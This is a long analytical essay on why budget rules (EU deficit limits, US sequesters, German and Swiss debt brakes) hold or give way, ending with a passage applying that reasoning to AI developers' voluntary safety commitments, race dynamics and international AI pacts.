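On 24 November the Commission recommended a finding on Bulgaria, which ministers are due to consider on 11 December. It has not yet recommended a fine, although some news reports describe the step as a request for one. Strupczewski (2026), in *EU-Kommission fordert im Defizitstreit Geldstrafe für Bulgarien*, writes that Bulgaria would be the first euro country to pay a fine for excessive spending. If ministers agree with the finding, the Commission must recommend a fine within 20 days. Fakti.bg's *Tsvetelina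 Petkova to Rumen Radev* (2026) adds that the Commission will recommend one only after a new regulation on fines comes into force, in January 2027 at the latest.

The new regulation matters a great deal to Bulgaria, because it cuts the fine to a tenth of its present size. This is what the successive rules would mean for an economy of €125 billion, about the size of Bulgaria's, with a deficit of 5 per cent of GDP:

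| Rules | Penalty, share of GDP | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.4% a year, first as a deposit | €500 million |
| 2011 | 0.2% | €250 million |
| Proposed in October 2025 | up to 0.02%, repeatable every six months | €25 million |

A country that ignores a formal notice faces a fine of up to 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months, according to the European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure*. Hungary can't be fined this way because it isn't in the euro, but both countries could lose some EU funding.

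The Commission proposed reducing the fine nine months before Bulgaria's procedure began, so the change was not meant to help Bulgaria. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, gave the general reason that very large sanctions were difficult to apply, according to Mediafax's *Bulgaria, amenințată cu prima amendă din istoria UE pentru încălcarea regulilor fiscale* (2026). A large fine also increases the deficit of the country that pays it.

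But €25 million is tiny compared with overspending of about €2.9 billion, so a government that cared only about money would pay it and keep overspending. The EU can impose a fine this small, whereas its earlier penalty, though large enough to deter, was too large to impose. The remaining deterrents are embarrassment, the possible loss of EU funds and the chance that lenders will ask for higher interest. Fakti.bg's *Pekанов* (2026) reports that Atanas Pekanov, Bulgaria's deputy prime minister, called the fine more symbolic than anything else, but also said that it would be unpleasant to be the first.

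Pekanov also thinks the Commission is treating his country unfairly, because Bulgaria's debt is about 30 per cent of GDP and France's is several times higher. The record since 2003 gives small countries some reason for suspicion. But on net expenditure, the measure the rules now use, France's overrun is much smaller than Bulgaria's. In June the Commission expected French net expenditure to grow by 1.4 per cent in 2026, against an agreed 1.2 per cent. A fair test of bias would need a large country that had overspent as badly as Bulgaria, and there isn't one among the current cases.

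### Has anyone ever paid?

No member state has paid a fine under the pact's excessive deficit procedure, as Dombrovskis himself says in Fakti.bg's *Parushev* (2026), but two have paid fines for misreporting their figures. The Council fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had concealed health spending for years, and it fined Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over the misreported debts of the state of Salzburg. The EU gained the power to impose such fines in 2011, in response to the Greek revisions.

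Both fines were about the size of the one Bulgaria may face, which lends some support to Dombrovskis's view that smaller penalties are easier to apply. They were probably also easier to justify, because whether a figure is false is a matter of fact, and ministers cannot blame a recession for a false figure as they can for a deficit.

The EU has also come close to withholding money. In March 2012 the Council suspended €495 million of development funding that Hungary was due to receive from January 2013, because Hungary had not done enough about its deficit. Hungary took further measures, and the Council lifted the suspension in June, before Hungary lost any money. Because a threat can change a government's policy without being carried out, the number of fines is a poor measure of whether the limits had any effect.

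### Did the limits change budgets?

The Board's secretariat keeps a database that compares each country's figures with the EU's rules on deficits, debt, spending and the underlying budget balance. Between 1998 and the pandemic, countries complied in just over half of all cases. France and Italy complied much less often than Sweden and Luxembourg.

These rates don't measure what the limits achieved. Sweden would probably have run small deficits anyway, so its compliance is little evidence that the rules worked. France might have borrowed even more without them. Judging the effect requires estimating what governments would have done with no limit.

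In *Bunching at 3 Percent*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Caselli and Wingender (2018) estimated how deficits would have been spread without the 3 per cent limit and compared this with the deficits that EU countries reported. They describe the limit as a magnet, since many more countries than expected were close to 3 per cent. Large deficits were rarer than expected, but so were surpluses.

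The fall in large deficits is the best evidence that the limit reduced some governments' borrowing, even though none ever paid a fine for breaking it. The fall in surpluses is harder to explain, because in the theory of spending caps, a cap restrains only governments that would have exceeded it. Some European governments that would have stayed below the limit seem to have treated 3 per cent as a normal deficit, or as permission to borrow that much. If so, the limit led prudent governments to borrow a little more, and it reduced total borrowing by less than the fall in large deficits suggests. It also left those countries with less room to borrow in the next recession.

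Bulgaria may be a recent example of the magnet. Its deficit was 3.0 per cent of GDP in 2024, the last full year before the EU assessed whether it could join the euro. The deficit was 4 per cent in 2025 and will be about 5 per cent in 2026. One country is weak evidence, and Bulgaria's government blames the larger deficits on problems that had built up over years. But the other members can withhold the reward of joining the euro without fining anyone, and they lose that leverage once a country has joined.

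Reported deficits can also bunch at 3 per cent because governments adjust the reports. Creative accounting means meeting a numerical limit by reclassifying items while the underlying conduct stays the same. In principle a government's debt should rise each year by the amount of its deficit. In practice there is a remainder:

change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment

Suppose a government borrows €10 billion, spends €6 billion of it on salaries and puts €4 billion into a loss-making state railway. If it records the €4 billion as a purchase of shares, the deficit is only €6 billion, because buying an asset doesn't count as spending. The debt still rises by €10 billion, so the stock-flow adjustment is €4 billion. Many such adjustments have legitimate causes. A government may borrow early to build up cash, or a change in exchange rates may alter the value of its foreign debt. But legitimate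 adjustments should not be related to how close the government is to a deficit limit.

Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What Do Deficits Tell Us about Debt?*, found that once the pact was in place, EU governments used stock-flow adjustments to hide part of their deficits. They did this most with the part caused by recessions, when cutting spending or raising taxes would have hurt most. This fits the theory the paper tested, in which a government weighs the burden of obeying the rule against the damage to its reputation if people notice the trick.

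Their result makes Caselli and Wingender's less encouraging. Some of the large deficits that seemed to disappear were probably just recorded as something else. This is unlikely to be true of all of them, because they would eventually have appeared in the debt figures, and some countries did cut their deficits substantially before joining the euro. It remains uncertain how much of the bunching came from real restraint.

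Limits on net expenditure change which accounting labels help a government stay under its ceiling. Recording a cost as the purchase of an asset instead of as spending still helps, and a government now also gains by calling a measure one-off or, while the escape clause lasts, defence. A new road to a port near the border might plausibly be classed as either transport or defence, and it counts fully against the ceiling only if it is classed as transport.

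## Why have some budget rules held while others gave way?

The EU's deficit limits depend on governments judging one another. A country that limits its own borrowing has a different problem, because the parliament that must obey the limit can usually change it. The United States tried to solve this with automatic spending cuts, but its limits lasted five years. Germany wrote its limit into the constitution, where a court could enforce it, and the limit lasted sixteen years before parliament exempted most new borrowing. Switzerland also put its rule in the constitution and has kept it since 2003, although its courts can't strike down a federal budget.

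### Automatic cuts in the United States

In 1985 the federal deficit was 5.1 per cent of GDP, and Congress couldn't agree on how to reduce it, so it passed a law meant to force itself to agree later. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a limit for each year's deficit, falling from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too high, the president had to order a "sequester", a set of automatic cuts split equally between defence and other programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) lists many exemptions, including state pensions and food stamps, which meant deeper cuts for everything else. Senator Phil Gramm later said that he and his colleagues wanted the threat of cuts to produce a compromise, and never wanted the cuts to happen.

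Congress gave the job of calculating the cuts to the Comptroller General, who heads its audit office. In July 1986 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that an official answerable to Congress couldn't direct the president in this way, which left the limits without enforcement. Congress repaired the law in 1987 by giving the calculation to the president's budget office. It also raised the 1988 deficit limit from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

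The repaired law relied on a forecast by an office that worked for one of the parties the limit applied to. An optimistic forecast could prevent the cuts, and if the deficit turned out larger than forecast, nobody had to make up the difference. Selling assets, a familiar form of creative accounting, also counted as reducing the deficit.

*Budget Sequesters* (Keith 2004) traces what happened to the cuts. The $11.7 billion in cuts for 1986 took full effect. The $20 billion in cuts for 1988 lasted two months before a budget deal replaced them, and Congress later reduced the $16.1 billion in cuts for 1990 by more than two-thirds. In those three years, the actual deficit exceeded the limit by an average of about $60 billion.

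The limits became impossible to meet in 1990, when the economy was slowing and the government was paying for the collapse of hundreds of savings banks. In October the budget office forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion for the next fiscal year, against a limit of $64 billion. The gap was only about 6 per cent of total federal spending. But because of the exemptions, the law required cuts of 34.7 per cent in the defence programmes it covered and 31.6 per cent in the non-defence ones, while American troops were deploying to the Persian Gulf.

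President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion. The plan broke Bush's promise not to raise taxes. The new Budget Enforcement Act capped the spending that Congress approves each year. It also required Congress to pay for any new tax cut or benefit increase, a rule known as pay-as-you-go. A recession could increase the deficit without breaching either rule, much as it can under the EU's present spending ceilings.

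These rules worked better. Keith records only two sequesters under them, both in the first year, and one resulted from a drafting error. The budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001, although a booming economy accounted for much of this. The surpluses then weakened the case for restraint. Congress classified ordinary costs as emergencies, including the 2000 census, even though the Constitution requires a census every ten years. In December 2002 it cancelled the remaining pay-as-you-go obligations.

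Gramm-Rudman-Hollings had some effect. Mitchell (1990), in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, calculated that federal spending had grown by 1.4 per cent a year after inflation since 1985, compared with 4 per cent in the previous five years. He was campaigning to keep the law, and the end of a military build-up explains part of the slowdown. But the threat of drastic cuts in 1990 produced the compromise Gramm had wanted, although that compromise abandoned the law's limits.

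### Germany's court and Germany's exemption

In 2009 Germany put a "debt brake" into its constitution. The brake limited the federal government's structural deficit, the part that remains after adjusting for the business cycle, to 0.35 per cent of GDP, and later barred the sixteen states from running a structural deficit at all. Parliament could lift the limit in an emergency beyond the government's control, but had to adopt a plan to repay the money. A quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, could ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review a budget, so the opposition could start a case without the government's consent.

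For most of the next decade, the federal government could comply with the brake easily because tax revenue grew strongly and interest rates fell. The federal budget had no deficit from 2014 to 2019. Parliament suspended the limit in 2020 because of the pandemic and kept it suspended through 2022.

The government began to struggle with the limit when it tried to return to it. Parliament had approved pandemic borrowing for 2021, and €60 billion of it was left over. In early 2022 the governing parties moved this permission to borrow into a climate fund so that they could use it in later years, when the brake would apply again. Members of the conservative opposition sued, and on 15 November 2023 the Court declared the transfer void. It held that the government hadn't explained how climate projects would help overcome the pandemic, and that emergency borrowing had to take place in the year of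 the emergency. Parliament had also passed the change after 2021 was over.

The ruling left a large hole in the budget. The government declared another emergency for 2023, this time retroactively, then spent a year arguing about what to cut. In November 2024 Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed his finance minister, who had refused to suspend the brake again, and the coalition collapsed.

The conservatives had won the court case and campaigned for the brake in the election of February 2025. Within weeks of winning, they agreed with the Social Democrats to amend it. Parties outside the agreement had won enough seats to block the necessary two-thirds majority in the new Bundestag, so the outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment in March. Under the new terms, described in *Reform der Schuldenbremse* (Dullien 2026), governments may borrow without limit for defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP.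 A separate fund may borrow €500 billion over twelve years for infrastructure and climate protection, and the states together may now run structural deficits of 0.35 per cent of GDP.

Part of this change was a response to news rather than a case of time inconsistency. The American government had just suspended military aid to Ukraine, and German leaders doubted that the United States would still defend Europe. But Germany's railways and bridges had been decaying for years, and the conservatives knew this when they campaigned for the brake. The infrastructure fund therefore looks more like time inconsistency, with the conservatives abandoning a promise that became inconvenient after the election.

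The old limit still exists, but it now covers only a small part of federal borrowing. According to the Bundesbank's *Public finances Monthly Report* (2026), the federal government plans a structural deficit of about 4¼ per cent of GDP in 2030. The old limit would allow just over 0.3 points of that, while the defence exemption provides 2.9 points and the infrastructure fund 1 point. Even this plan assumes savings worth 1 per cent of GDP that the government hasn't yet specified. The government has also postponed repaying its emergency loans from 2028 to 2033, after an earlier postponement from 2023. The Bundesbank's *Outlook for public finances based on the three-stage approach* shows that public debt could approach 90 per cent of GDP by 2040 under the amended rules.

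The governing parties promised a lasting reform and appointed a commission of fifteen experts and politicians to design it. The commission finished in July 2026 with three rival proposals. Stevenson (2026), in *Blatt*, reports that the conservative camp wanted to keep the limit of 0.35 per cent while debt exceeds 60 per cent of GDP, and to return defence to the ordinary budget by 2035. Experts close to the Social Democrats wanted to return defence by 2040 and to allow borrowing of another 0.8 per cent of GDP for investment. Two economists proposed following the EU's rules and making full employment an equal goal. taz's *Wirtschaftsexperten zu Haushalt für 2027* reports that in November the government's Council of Economic Experts recommended starting to replace borrowing for defence with taxes from 2031. Parliament hasn't adopted any of these proposals.

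### Switzerland's account of past overruns

Swiss federal debt almost tripled during the 1990s. In December 2001 about 85 per cent of voters approved a constitutional debt brake, which took effect in 2003. It sets a ceiling on federal spending each year:

spending ceiling = revenue × (trend output / actual output)

The government may spend about 2 per cent more than it collects when output is 2 per cent below its trend, and must run a surplus of about the same size when output is 2 per cent above it. Any overrun goes into a "compensation account", and the government has to make it up in later years. Parliament can approve extra spending in exceptional circumstances, but only with a majority of all members of both chambers, and since 2010 it has had to make up that spending too.

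Switzerland's debt brake forced savings almost as soon as it took effect. A slump in revenue revealed a structural deficit of about 3 billion francs, roughly 6 per cent of federal spending. Parliament gave itself until 2007 to remove the deficit and passed two packages of savings. By 2006 the budget was back in surplus. Federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to 97 billion in 2019, and roughly halved as a share of GDP. Ministries regularly spent less than their budgets allowed, and the unspent money reduced the debt further. *Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt* (Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid, 2020) compared Switzerland with a weighted mix of similar countries and concluded that the brake itself had reduced the debt.

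The pandemic added more than 20 billion francs to Switzerland's debt. Exceptional spending normally has to be made up within six years, but parliament extended the deadline to 2035. Like the Germans, the Swiss postponed repayment when it would have been painful.

The brake is under strain again. On 1 December 2026 the National Council, the lower house, began debating the 2027 budget. Blick's *Im Parlament beginnt der Krieg um die Budget-Milliarden* reports that the brake would allow an ordinary deficit of 653 million francs and that the government plans one of 486 million. The government had expected to miss the target by about 1.3 billion, but savings and higher company taxes closed the gap. The left objects to the savings, while the right-wing Swiss People's Party wants larger ones, and together they persuaded the chamber's finance committee to reject the budget by 15 votes to 9. Two days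 before the debate, voters had rejected a rise in value added tax to pay for pensions.

Switzerland has not yet found all the money for a larger army. *Hauptsache keine Steuern* (Lercher, 2026) reports that in August the Liberals, a centre-right party, proposed putting the army's budget ahead of the debt brake, a step the federal government considers unlawful. The proposal is close to what Germany did in 2025. Other politicians still treat the brake as fixed. Moneycab's *Nationalratskommission sagt Nein zum Bundesbudget für 2027* quotes Simon Stadler, vice-chairman of the National Council committee, who gave the brake as the reason the two sides must compromise.

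### Do rules work, or do prudent countries adopt them?

Three countries are too few to show how budget rules usually fare. The International Monetary Fund keeps a database of rules that set lasting numerical limits on budgets. Fewer than ten countries had such a rule in 1990, and about 105 did by 2021. Most of the countries with deficit limits exceeded them during the pandemic.

Governments often break national rules in ordinary years too. Reuter (2015), in *National Numerical Fiscal Rules*, checked the budgets of eleven EU countries against their own limits and found that they complied in only about half the years. Yet spending, deficits and debt moved closer to the limits after governments adopted them. For example, a government that cuts its deficit from 4 to 2 per cent of GDP after adopting a limit of 1 per cent still breaks the rule every year, though the rule may have halved its deficit.

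A government that reduces its deficit after adopting a budget rule might have done so anyway. Suppose ten prudent countries run deficits of 1 per cent and ten others run deficits of 4 per cent. Eight of the prudent countries adopt a rule, and so do two of the others. Countries with a rule will then have an average deficit of 1.6 per cent and countries without one 3.4 per cent, even if the rule has no effect. Economists call this the selection problem. It can also work in the opposite direction. The United States and Switzerland adopted their rules because their debts were growing, and in such cases a simple comparison could make a useful rule look worthless.

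*Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combined the results of 30 studies. Overall, they found that rules reduced deficits, but the evidence was considerably weaker in the studies that tried to account for selection.

In an IMF paper, *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?*, Caselli and Reynaud (2019) dealt with selection much as Athanasopoulos and colleagues did for central banks, by using neighbouring countries' rules to predict which governments would adopt one. After this adjustment, having a rule no longer improved budgets on average, but rules that scored well on design, including their legal basis and enforcement, still did. These results could mislead if whole regions were tightening their budgets at once.

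Comparisons within one country give stronger evidence. Krogstrup and Wälti (2008), in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Budgetary Outcomes?*, used past referendums to measure how much voters in each Swiss canton disliked deficits. Cantons with strict rules had better budgets even after allowing for voters' preferences.

*Do Fiscal Rules Matter?* (Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano, 2016) examines deficit limits that Italy's national government imposed on towns. In 2001 the government exempted towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants, and deficits then rose in towns just below that size compared with towns just above it. There is little reason to think a town of 4,900 people is less prudent than one of 5,100, so the exemption probably caused the difference. The study shows that a limit can work when a higher level of government imposes it, but national parliaments usually have to impose limits on themselves.

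### Watchdogs that can't bite

A fiscal council is an independent public body that forecasts or judges a government's budget but doesn't set it. It mainly makes breaches of budget rules harder to hide. In 1987, for example, an independent forecaster could have stopped the American president's budget office from using optimistic forecasts to avoid cuts, if the law had made the independent forecast binding.

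The IMF's research on these councils is moderately encouraging. *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* (Debrun and Kinda, 2014) found that having a council made no clear difference to budgets by itself, but countries did better if their council was independent of politicians, monitored a budget rule and had a presence in the media. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) found that countries with councils made less optimistic forecasts and complied more with their rules. The selection problem applies here too, because a government that intends to hide its deficits has little reason to create a well-staffed council.

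Every EU member now has a fiscal council, but the councils' recent warnings have had little effect. In a survey last winter, just over a quarter of the councils thought their country was likely to comply fully with its EU spending ceiling for 2026, according to the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026). The network repeated the survey in the summer, and its *European Fiscal Monitor Summer 2026* (2026) reports that councils in nine countries doubted that debt would be falling by the end of the current plans. It adds that the same problems recur and governments do not correct them.

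Another difficulty in Germany is that its main budget watchdog, the Stability Council, consists of federal and state ministers, and independent experts only advise it. The finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, is one of its chairmen. In October 2026 his ministry reported that federal plans would miss three of the council's four criteria from 2028. The council should then have examined whether the federal government faced a budget emergency. Presse Augsburg's *Klingbeils Haushaltsplanung verstößt wohl gegen Stabilitätsvorgaben* reports that ministers instead planned to change the criteria, possibly as early as 3 December. They had a good reason, because the constitution already exempted defence and the criteria had not been updated to match. But an independent council might have asked for savings first. The economist Niklas Potrafke had told the Bundestag in 2025 that looser borrowing limits called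 for stricter monitoring.

### What the three cases rule out

Constitutional rank is the most obvious explanation for Switzerland's success, though constitutional rules can still be loosened. Congress could replace Gramm-Rudman-Hollings with an ordinary law, whereas changing the Swiss constitution requires a referendum. Germany's debt brake was also in the constitution, but two-thirds of both chambers voted to loosen it. The high threshold probably delayed that by at least a year. It now also protects the exemptions, because restoring a strict limit would take another two-thirds majority. According to taz's *Kommission zur Schuldenbremse*, the failure of the debt brake commission has made that majority harder to find.

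Having an outside judge doesn't explain which rules held either. Germany had the strongest one, its Constitutional Court, but parliament loosened the borrowing limit sixteen months after the Court enforced it. The Court did stop the government from getting round the limit by reclassifying its loans, so politicians who wanted to borrow more had to change the rule openly. The EU's finance ministers couldn't achieve this in 2003.

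A more useful difference between the formulas is that Gramm-Rudman-Hollings set fixed dollar limits, which could be suspended in a recession, while the German and Swiss limits adjusted for the business cycle. Allowing for the cycle probably helped, though Germany's limit still gave way. How much time each government had to adjust may matter more. The Americans in 1990 and the Swiss in 2003 both had to close gaps of about 6 per cent of federal spending. The Swiss took about four years, whereas American law required the whole amount in one year from a fraction of the budget. But a government that can always get more time may never adjust, and Switzerland's extension doesn't end until 2035.

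A mild first test doesn't seem to explain why some rules lasted. Germany had the mildest start of the three and still loosened its rule in 2025, whereas Switzerland had to make savings in the first year. If anything, Swiss politicians may have learned from those early savings to plan around the ceiling, while a decade of easy compliance gave German politicians very little practice in cutting spending.

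The remaining explanation, public support, fits best but is the hardest to measure. Swiss voters approved their debt brake, and they can block many of the tax rises that would make it easier to meet. Yet polls in late 2023 suggested that most Germans wanted to keep their brake too. Voters who support a limit in general may stop supporting it when they face a threat they consider more serious than debt.

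Switzerland hasn't faced such a threat. Its government plans to add about 300 million francs to defence spending in 2027, under half a per cent of the federal budget. Germany plans to spend about €150 billion on defence that year, two-thirds of it from additional borrowing. Switzerland isn't in NATO, so it doesn't have to meet the alliance's spending goals. Its debt brake may be stronger than Germany's, or it may only have faced less pressure.

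### When keeping the rule does the damage

Critics of the German debt brake think its worst effects came while governments were obeying it. Since the early 2000s, German public investment has barely covered the wear and tear on existing roads, schools and railways. In 2024 two research institutes, one close to the trade unions and the other to employers, jointly estimated that the country needed about €600 billion of extra public investment over ten years. A deficit limit applies equally to borrowing for a bridge and borrowing for pensions. Politicians who need to save will often postpone the bridge, because pensioners would notice a cut immediately, while drivers might not notice the decay for years.

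Germany's accounts reflected the debt it avoided but not the repairs it put off. Klingbeil argues that delay will cost far more in the long run, according to *Expertengremium rechnet mit stark steigender Verschuldung in Deutschland* (Krämer, 2026). The limit may also have been tighter than necessary. *Lektionen für die Reform der Schuldenbremse* (Schnitzer, 2026) presents simulations of German debt under the old rule. The Council of Economic Experts, which Schnitzer chairs, concluded in 2024 that the rule was stricter than sustainable public finances required.

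Defenders reply that politicians blame the debt brake for the results of their own priorities. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft's *„Modernisierung“ der Schuldenbremse* (2025), from a think tank that favours free markets, says the brake is easy to blame for every ministry that wants more money. The timing supports this view. Investment was already weak before 2009, and between 2014 and 2019 the federal government could have borrowed more within the limit but chose to balance its budget.

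The loosening in 2025 provides a test of both arguments. According to the Bundesbank, federal investment in infrastructure was €1 billion lower in 2025 than in 2024, but in the draft budget for 2027 it is €17 billion higher than in 2024. So investment seems to be rising now that the government can borrow for it. But the draft budget includes €46 billion of borrowing meant for this investment, so nearly two-thirds of the money is replacing funds that the government has used elsewhere. The share that adds to investment may rise, since large projects take years to plan and approve.

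The German Greens want to permanently exempt investment from the debt brake. Their paper *Schuldenbremsenreformkommission droht zu scheitern* (2026) cites Switzerland as a country that has secured infrastructure funding for many years. Switzerland has done so under a strict borrowing limit. It pays for its railways from a permanent fund that receives earmarked taxes. When voters approved the fund in 2014, they also accepted a small rise in value added tax to help finance it.

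## Is an AI developer's problem the same as a central banker's?

German politicians loosened their debt brake in 2025 partly because of new doubts about American protection and partly because of the decay of the railways, which was already well known. A company may also have several reasons for abandoning an AI limit, which is a promise not to train or release AI systems past a stated point unless stated conditions are met. Making the promise harder to break would help with some of those reasons and make others worse.

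By 2024 the leading developers Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies of the kind Holden Karnofsky calls if-then commitments. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and if necessary it will delay releasing or developing the model until they are.

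His main example is a model whose advice could give an amateur a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both would probably have to pause as its models approached this capability.

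Karnofsky thought that people who expect dangerous AI soon and people who don't could both accept such a promise, since it requires little unless the danger appears. But this also makes the promise easy to sign if you expect never to have to keep it. He didn't think voluntary promises would stop companies from racing for large profits, and expected that regulation and probably international coordination would be necessary. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, also sees voluntary promises as a good start that stronger measures must soon follow.

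### When others have already acted on the promise

A developer that promises to stop at a certain point may face the same time inconsistency as in the patent example. It may gain a lot before it gets there, because researchers who care about safety join the company, legislators see less need for a law, and rivals adopt similar limits. By the time the limit binds, the developer already has much of the benefit, and keeping the promise is mostly to its disadvantage.

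Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer gains 10 if people believe its promise and loses 6 by keeping it, which leaves it 4 ahead. Once people have acted on the promise, breaking it avoids the loss of 6 and gives up only the part of the gain that people can still take back, say 3. People who foresee this won't act on the promise, so the developer gains nothing. A penalty of more than 3 for breaking the promise would make it believable and leave the developer 4 better off. In this case, binding itself helps the developer for the same reason that it helps a central bank.

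It matters a great deal how easily people who relied on a promise can reverse their decisions. Houses on a flood plain can't be moved, but researchers can resign and legislators can still pass a law. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Karnofsky, who by then worked there and had led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One reader commented that many people had relied on the promise and even made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Without those details, it is hard to tell how much Anthropic gained from the promise.

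Regulators can face time inconsistency too. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a regulator who may lose the incentive to enforce a limit as the technology advances. A developer who expects this may stop early or press on in order to influence the later rules. The paper derives a limit that the regulator would still want to enforce whatever the developer has done so far. Under the paper's assumptions, this is a speed limit that adapts over time.

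### When money has changed the judge

Managers at a company that has raised billions and nearly finished training a model will find it easier to believe that the model is safe, and they may be sincere. Their problem is closer to present bias than to the flood-plain example, because their own judgement has shifted. A binding promise can help by taking the decision away from them.

But the developer must also give up control over the measurement that triggers the commitment. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company could have been forced to pause if it declared that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds. Karnofsky writes that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. The American president's budget office had a similar incentive in 1987, when an optimistic forecast was enough to avoid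 spending cuts.

Karnofsky's solution was to remove the automatic consequence so that the company could assess its models more honestly. A developer could instead keep the consequence and have an outsider assess its models. Karnofsky favours outside review but is wary of requiring it yet. Few organisations are both qualified and free of ties to Anthropic, and the company would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer.

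Even a promise without a strict penalty can have some effect. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden answers, about chemical and biological weapons, which required many departments to cooperate. He thinks the policy worked mainly because everyone at the company knew that its leaders had publicly declared such goals, so any decision that endangered one met resistance. He is an interested witness, since he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her, as he disclosed in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024). One reader of his 2026 post, who admitted spending only a few hours on the question, thought about ten hours of effort would still be enough to jailbreak almost any model.

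### When rivals haven't stopped

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic's main argument for dropping the promise was that it would fall behind if it slowed down and others didn't. A model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why binding oneself doesn't solve this problem. Two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and works at normal speed. An unsafe one skips them and works faster, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

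The table shows the average payoff per round of development. It uses values from the paper, with unsafe development 1.5 times as fast as safe development, and assumes a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | A gets 51, B gets 51 | A gets 0.6, B gets 76.2 |
| **A is unsafe** | A gets 76.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 38.5, B gets 38.5 |

The developers would rather both be safe than both be unsafe, but each does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

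Now suppose that A binds itself to safety so firmly that nobody doubts it. The best response for its rival, B, is to be unsafe and collect 76.2, which leaves A with 0.6, far less than the 38.5 it would have had without the promise. This differs from a central bank's binding promise of zero inflation, which leads people to expect zero inflation, as the bank wanted.

A promise works better if it applies only when both developers make it and if breaking it carries a large penalty. In the table, a penalty above 25.2 would be enough to keep both developers safe. Han and colleagues study promises of this kind. Developers who promise and then cheat lose speed, but those who decline to promise face no penalty for being unsafe. In one example, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and slows the developer who imposes it by only 0.3, so the honest developer still finishes first. In another,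 punishing slows the honest developer by a full point, which brings it to a standstill. An outside institution could impose the penalty instead.

Han and colleagues conclude that such promises lead to good outcomes at every level of risk they consider, but only if the promises are enforced. Punishing all unsafe development would discourage even risks low enough to be worth taking. In the model, though, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If it could also kill bystanders, the public would want precautions at levels of risk that both developers would accept.

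Karnofsky denies that the current race is a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A rival in the table would do that too, so the disagreement must be over whether such companies would want a joint pause. That may depend on how dangerous they think AI is. If B puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent, it values both being unsafe at 61.6 and both being safe at 51, so it would refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement.

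If B instead puts the chance of disaster at 70 per cent, being unsafe against a safe rival is worth 45.7 to B, less than the 51 it gets by being safe too. A's binding promise would then persuade B to be safe. In this example, a binding promise works in a race if the rival puts the chance of disaster above about two-thirds.

A pause might itself change what rivals believe. Williams and Freund think it would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considered the risks serious. Karnofsky expects that today it would make the company look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He describes a long "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but can't yet convince others that it is high.

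### Why a pact between states is a closer model

A government can end the race between its own developers by imposing the same limit on all of them, though a national law doesn't bind foreign developers. The developers it does bind may welcome the limit. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models firms that contribute to an AI system at successive stages, and finds cases in which both would pay to be regulated because regulation guarantees that the other will do its part.

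In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs about twelve months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. The leader can therefore pause briefly on its own without being caught. A longer slowdown can backfire. In Gan's example, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world, because the follower has time to catch up at a stage when both have very powerful systems.

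A pact can hold in this model if each country gains at least as much from it as it spends on the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frontier sooner. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls from twelve months to less than six over two years, and the pact can hold for only about nineteen months. It could hold for almost thirty-two months if monitoring cost half as much, but could never start if monitoring cost twice as much. These figures come from an invented scenario with assumed payoffs, so they don't predict how long a real pact would last.

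Europe's deficit limits have the same basic structure, but France couldn't overtake its neighbours by borrowing, so finance ministers could argue for years about what to do. Members of an AI pact might have only months to respond to a breach, but they would also have a stronger incentive to watch each other than the finance ministers did. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* relies on that incentive in its proposal to turn if-then commitments into an agreement between states.

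### When the limit was wrong

A developer may also learn that its limit was a mistake, in which case binding itself does harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another paper by the economist Gan, shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1 per cent and to delay AI development by no more than a year. It has to make both promises before anyone knows how productive safety research will be.

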